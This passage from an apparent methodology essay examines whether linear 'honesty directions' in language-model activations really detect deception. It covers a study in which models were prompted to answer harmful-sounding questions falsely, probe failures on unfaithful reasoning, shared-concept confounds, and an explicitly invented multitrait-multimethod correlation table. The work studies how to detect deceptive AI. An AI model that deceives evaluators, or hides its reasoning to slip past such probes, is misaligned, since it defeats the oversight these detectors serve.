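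*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* comes closer to measuring deception in a different way. Its probes, trained on Zou and colleagues' pairs, score answers to mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful. A prompt instructs the model to give deliberately false answers to harmful questions. If the model can solve the harmless version of a problem but gets the harmful-sounding one wrong, the paper counts the answer as deceptive. For comparison, GPT-5 judges the same responses using the model's written reasoning and answer.

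The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of deceptive answers that a detector catches with the share of the answers it flags that are in fact deceptive. The probe and GPT-5 both scored 96% on QwQ-32B, and scored 73% and 74% respectively on Qwen3-32B. Adding the probe's direction to QwQ-32B's activations, or subtracting it, moved the share of deceptive answers between 5% and 96%.

A linear score, a judgement of text and an intervention on the model are much more independent of one another than two lists of facts are. The result is also evidence against the idea that the probe measures compliance in this setting. The deceptive answers follow the prompt and the correct ones ignore it, so a probe that scored compliance as honesty would have ranked the deceptive answers as more honest.

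But the probe and GPT-5 both use the models' written reasoning. The probe's score averages over that reasoning as well as the answer, and the paper suggests that GPT-5 does well because the models state their plan to deceive in it. Both detectors may be responding to the stated plan. The paper also reports that the probes stop working on models whose written reasoning is unfaithful, as one would expect if the probes depended on it. Scoring only the final answer would test independence better.

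Hacking could also appeal to the lettered grid, whose shape people knew because they had made it. The nearest equivalent for honesty is a model that researchers have trained to lie. It is not a close equivalent, because the training determines what the model says, and whether the model believes otherwise is the question at issue.

### Several authors and one concept

The case for treating different authors as independent starts with their different labeling rules. Marks and Tegmark label by factual correctness, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues by whether a character deceives someone, and von Klinski and colleagues by what the model asserts as an ordinary assistant. If directions from all three datasets coincide, no single rule can explain what they share, because the other two groups did not use it. A critic who thinks one group misunderstood lying would then have to explain why the other two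 groups' datasets give the same direction.

Using datasets by different authors helps, but only with biases peculiar to each author. The authors all write in English and learned what honesty is from the same culture. They may well imagine a liar as someone who hedges and gives short answers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* suggests that probes built from narrow datasets rely on stylistic cues such as hedging, brevity and changes of register. If every author has the same picture of a liar, it will shape every dataset, however the paper defines honesty.

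Examples written by AI systems are not fully independent either. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come from different companies but learned from overlapping collections of human text, and the model under study learned from similar text. When Gemini writes a plausible falsehood and Llama processes it, both may have learned the same patterns in how falsehoods are worded, and those patterns have little to do with whether Llama represents the statement as true.

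A shared error can be tested once someone has named it. *Pressure-Testing* tested the idea that lying makes a model less certain of its next word, much as lying is supposed to burden a human mind. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the difference in uncertainty between honest and deceptive replies had no consistent sign. Removing everything in the activations that correlated with uncertainty hardly changed the probes' AUROCs. This explanation is therefore unlikely, but style remains a possible explanation.

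Whether a shared concept counts as an error depends on the claim, as Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out for brain scanners. If the claim is that the model has a direction separating what English speakers call honest from what they call dishonest, the authors' shared concept is what the direction should capture, so sharing it is not an error. A model trained on human writing could easily have learned that concept. A stronger claim is that the direction tracks whether the model itself is saying what it believes. Here the shared concept may mislead everyone, because the signs that accompany lying in people need not accompany it in a language model.

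If authors share a concept of lying, their datasets can also make a mixture of features look like a single feature. Suppose a model represents falsity along (1, 0) and the intention to mislead along (0, 1), and has no separate feature for lying. If every author writes lies that are equally false and misleading, every dataset gives the direction (1, 1), and all the cosines are 1. If one author's lies are mostly false, giving (1, 0.2), and another's are mostly misleading, giving (0.2, 1), the cosine drops to 0.38. Authors who share an everyday idea of a typical lie are likely to combine falsity and the intention to mislead in similar proportions. They would have to vary the proportions on purpose to find out whether the direction is a mixture.

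The name "honesty direction" is already an interpretation of the vector, whereas Hacking's "dense body" describes only how the dots look under an electron microscope. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from a contrast between flatterers and blunt critics, with no deceivers, and it transferred well to several datasets of lies. Anyone who went by agreement alone could have called it an honesty direction. "Bluntness direction" would better fit how it was built, but the transfer results don't show which name is right.

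A shared language and culture undermines agreement between datasets only if it could plausibly have produced that agreement. Chemists who learned from the same textbooks can still confirm each other's results. It is hard to see how a common idea of honesty could produce agreement between datasets about the locations of cities. The suspicion is much more reasonable for datasets that use role-play or instructions to deceive, because their authors have to decide how a dishonest character behaves.

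### Datasets written to disagree

One way to address the worry about shared concepts is to write datasets that should disagree if the suspected error is present, instead of collecting more that happen to agree. If a confound accompanies truth in every example, the directions can agree perfectly however strong the confound is and however many datasets are compared. If it accompanies truth in one dataset and falsehood in another, it moves their directions apart. The association between names does this, because it accompanies truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. A cosine of 0.9 between two such directions would limit the size of the error. If the truth and confound vectors are at right angles, the confound vector could be only about 23% as long as the truth vector.

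The authors' disagreement has to appear in their texts, not just in their labels. If two authors give opposite labels to the same sentences, their directions will have a cosine of −1 in any model. The dispute between von Klinski and colleagues and Ying and colleagues over true statements by a dishonest character is partly about labels.

Marks and Tegmark's negated statements illustrate the method well, since they reverse the association between a city and its country. Servedio and colleagues addressed another weakness, which is that random substitution produces absurd falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", so a probe might learn to detect absurdity. They used the model under study to score how well each possible wrong entry fits the sentence, and favoured the more plausible entries. They also dropped any fact whose true version scored as implausible, since the model may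 not have learned it. When they extended the test to answers the models had generated, they found that transfer remained difficult and that earlier findings held only in part.

They also reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's original experiment with the old dataset. Average accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B was 0.828, compared with 0.830 in the original paper. This close match rules out mistakes in the original code or reporting, but it can't show whether absurdity affected the results, because the statements were equally absurd in both experiments.

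Datasets of this kind are limited too, because an author can reverse only a confound that somebody has thought of. Datasets by unconnected authors differ in many small, unplanned ways, and may by luck break a confound that nobody has noticed. The best arrangement would probably use both sources of variation. Each group could keep its direction fixed, as Jayabahu recommends for comparisons across conditions, and give it to a rival group, which would write new texts intended to make it fail.

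### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires. If people's answers to two questions about anxiety agree, both questions may measure anxiety, or people may simply tend to tick "yes". In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and correlating all the results in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less, even when they share a method (discriminant validity).

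For honesty directions, the distinctions replace the traits and the authors replace the methods. Suppose authors A, B and C each write three datasets, one contrasting true with false statements (1), one contrasting believed with disbelieved statements (2), and one contrasting obedient with disobedient replies (3). All nine directions come from the same model, layer and estimator. Each direction then scores the same new texts by a fourth author, in which truth, belief and obedience vary independently. If these varied together, the texts themselves would make the scores for different distinctions correlate.

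The entries below are invented correlations between the scores. Each diagonal entry is the agreement between two halves of the same dataset, which shows how reliable that direction is.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | | | | | | | | |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | | | | | | | |
| A3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | | | | | |
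| B2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | | | | |
| B3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | | | |
| C1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | | |
| C2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| C3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates the criterion that the diagonal should hold the highest values. It also restates that two authors' versions of one distinction should correlate more strongly than different distinctions do, both across authors and within one author's work. The matrix meets these criteria. For example, A's direction for disbelief correlates at 0.7 with B's, but at only 0.3 with A's direction for falsity. The distinction therefore predicts a direction better than the identity of the data's author does, which supports triangulation.

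An author effect reverses the two middle values.

| Pair of directions | Number of pairs | Pattern that supports triangulation | Author effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distinction, different authors | 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Different distinctions, same author | 9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Different distinctions, different authors | 18 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the author-effect pattern, A's three directions resemble one another far more than they resemble B's or C's, perhaps because A always writes the bad class in a hesitant tone. The nine correlations between different authors' directions for the same distinction are still positive, and at 0.3 they exceed the 0.2 between unrelated directions. Someone who studied only disbelief would find modest agreement between authors and might count it as support, because the author effect is visible only when each author's directions are also compared with one another.

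Each off-diagonal entry is a sum. Every pair of directions shares 0.2, perhaps through a general response to anything improper. In the triangulation pattern, a common distinction adds 0.5 and a common author adds 0.1. In the author-effect pattern, these two amounts are swapped. If every off-diagonal entry were instead 0.7, different authors' directions for disbelief would agree closely, but so would every other pair, and we couldn't attribute the agreement to belief in particular. The shared failure on compliance gives some reason to expect a pattern closer to this uniform one.

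Even a perfect pattern of correlations can't rule out a stereotype that all three authors share. If they all hedge more in disbelieved statements and do not hedge in their other datasets, hedging raises the same nine correlations as the distinction itself. The matrix can separate a distinction from an author, but separating it from a shared stereotype would still require datasets in which the two disagree.

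Other AI research also uses the matrix, and the results suggest that good agreement often hides failures. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measures six personality traits in simulated users by three methods. The correlation between methods for the same trait averaged 0.73 and was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests met all three criteria. For creative imagination, this correlation exceeded the trait's correlations with other traits measured by the same method in only 18% of tests. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies the matrix to measures of how well an explanation describes a network's internal workings. Measures of the same quality correlated at about 0.5, and more strongly when they also altered the network in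 the same way, which is a mild method effect.

No published study appears to have built such a matrix for honesty directions from different authors. The closest is *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which trains probes for deception by fabrication and by omission, each with and without an instruction to deceive. These four directions would form a small matrix, but one team wrote all the data, so it could reveal an effect of the instruction but not of the author. The labels for instructed deception also come from the prompt the model received, while those for spontaneous deception come from GPT-4.1 Mini's judgment. A low correlation between the instructed and spontaneous directions could therefore reflect the different labelling rules as easily as a difference inside the model.
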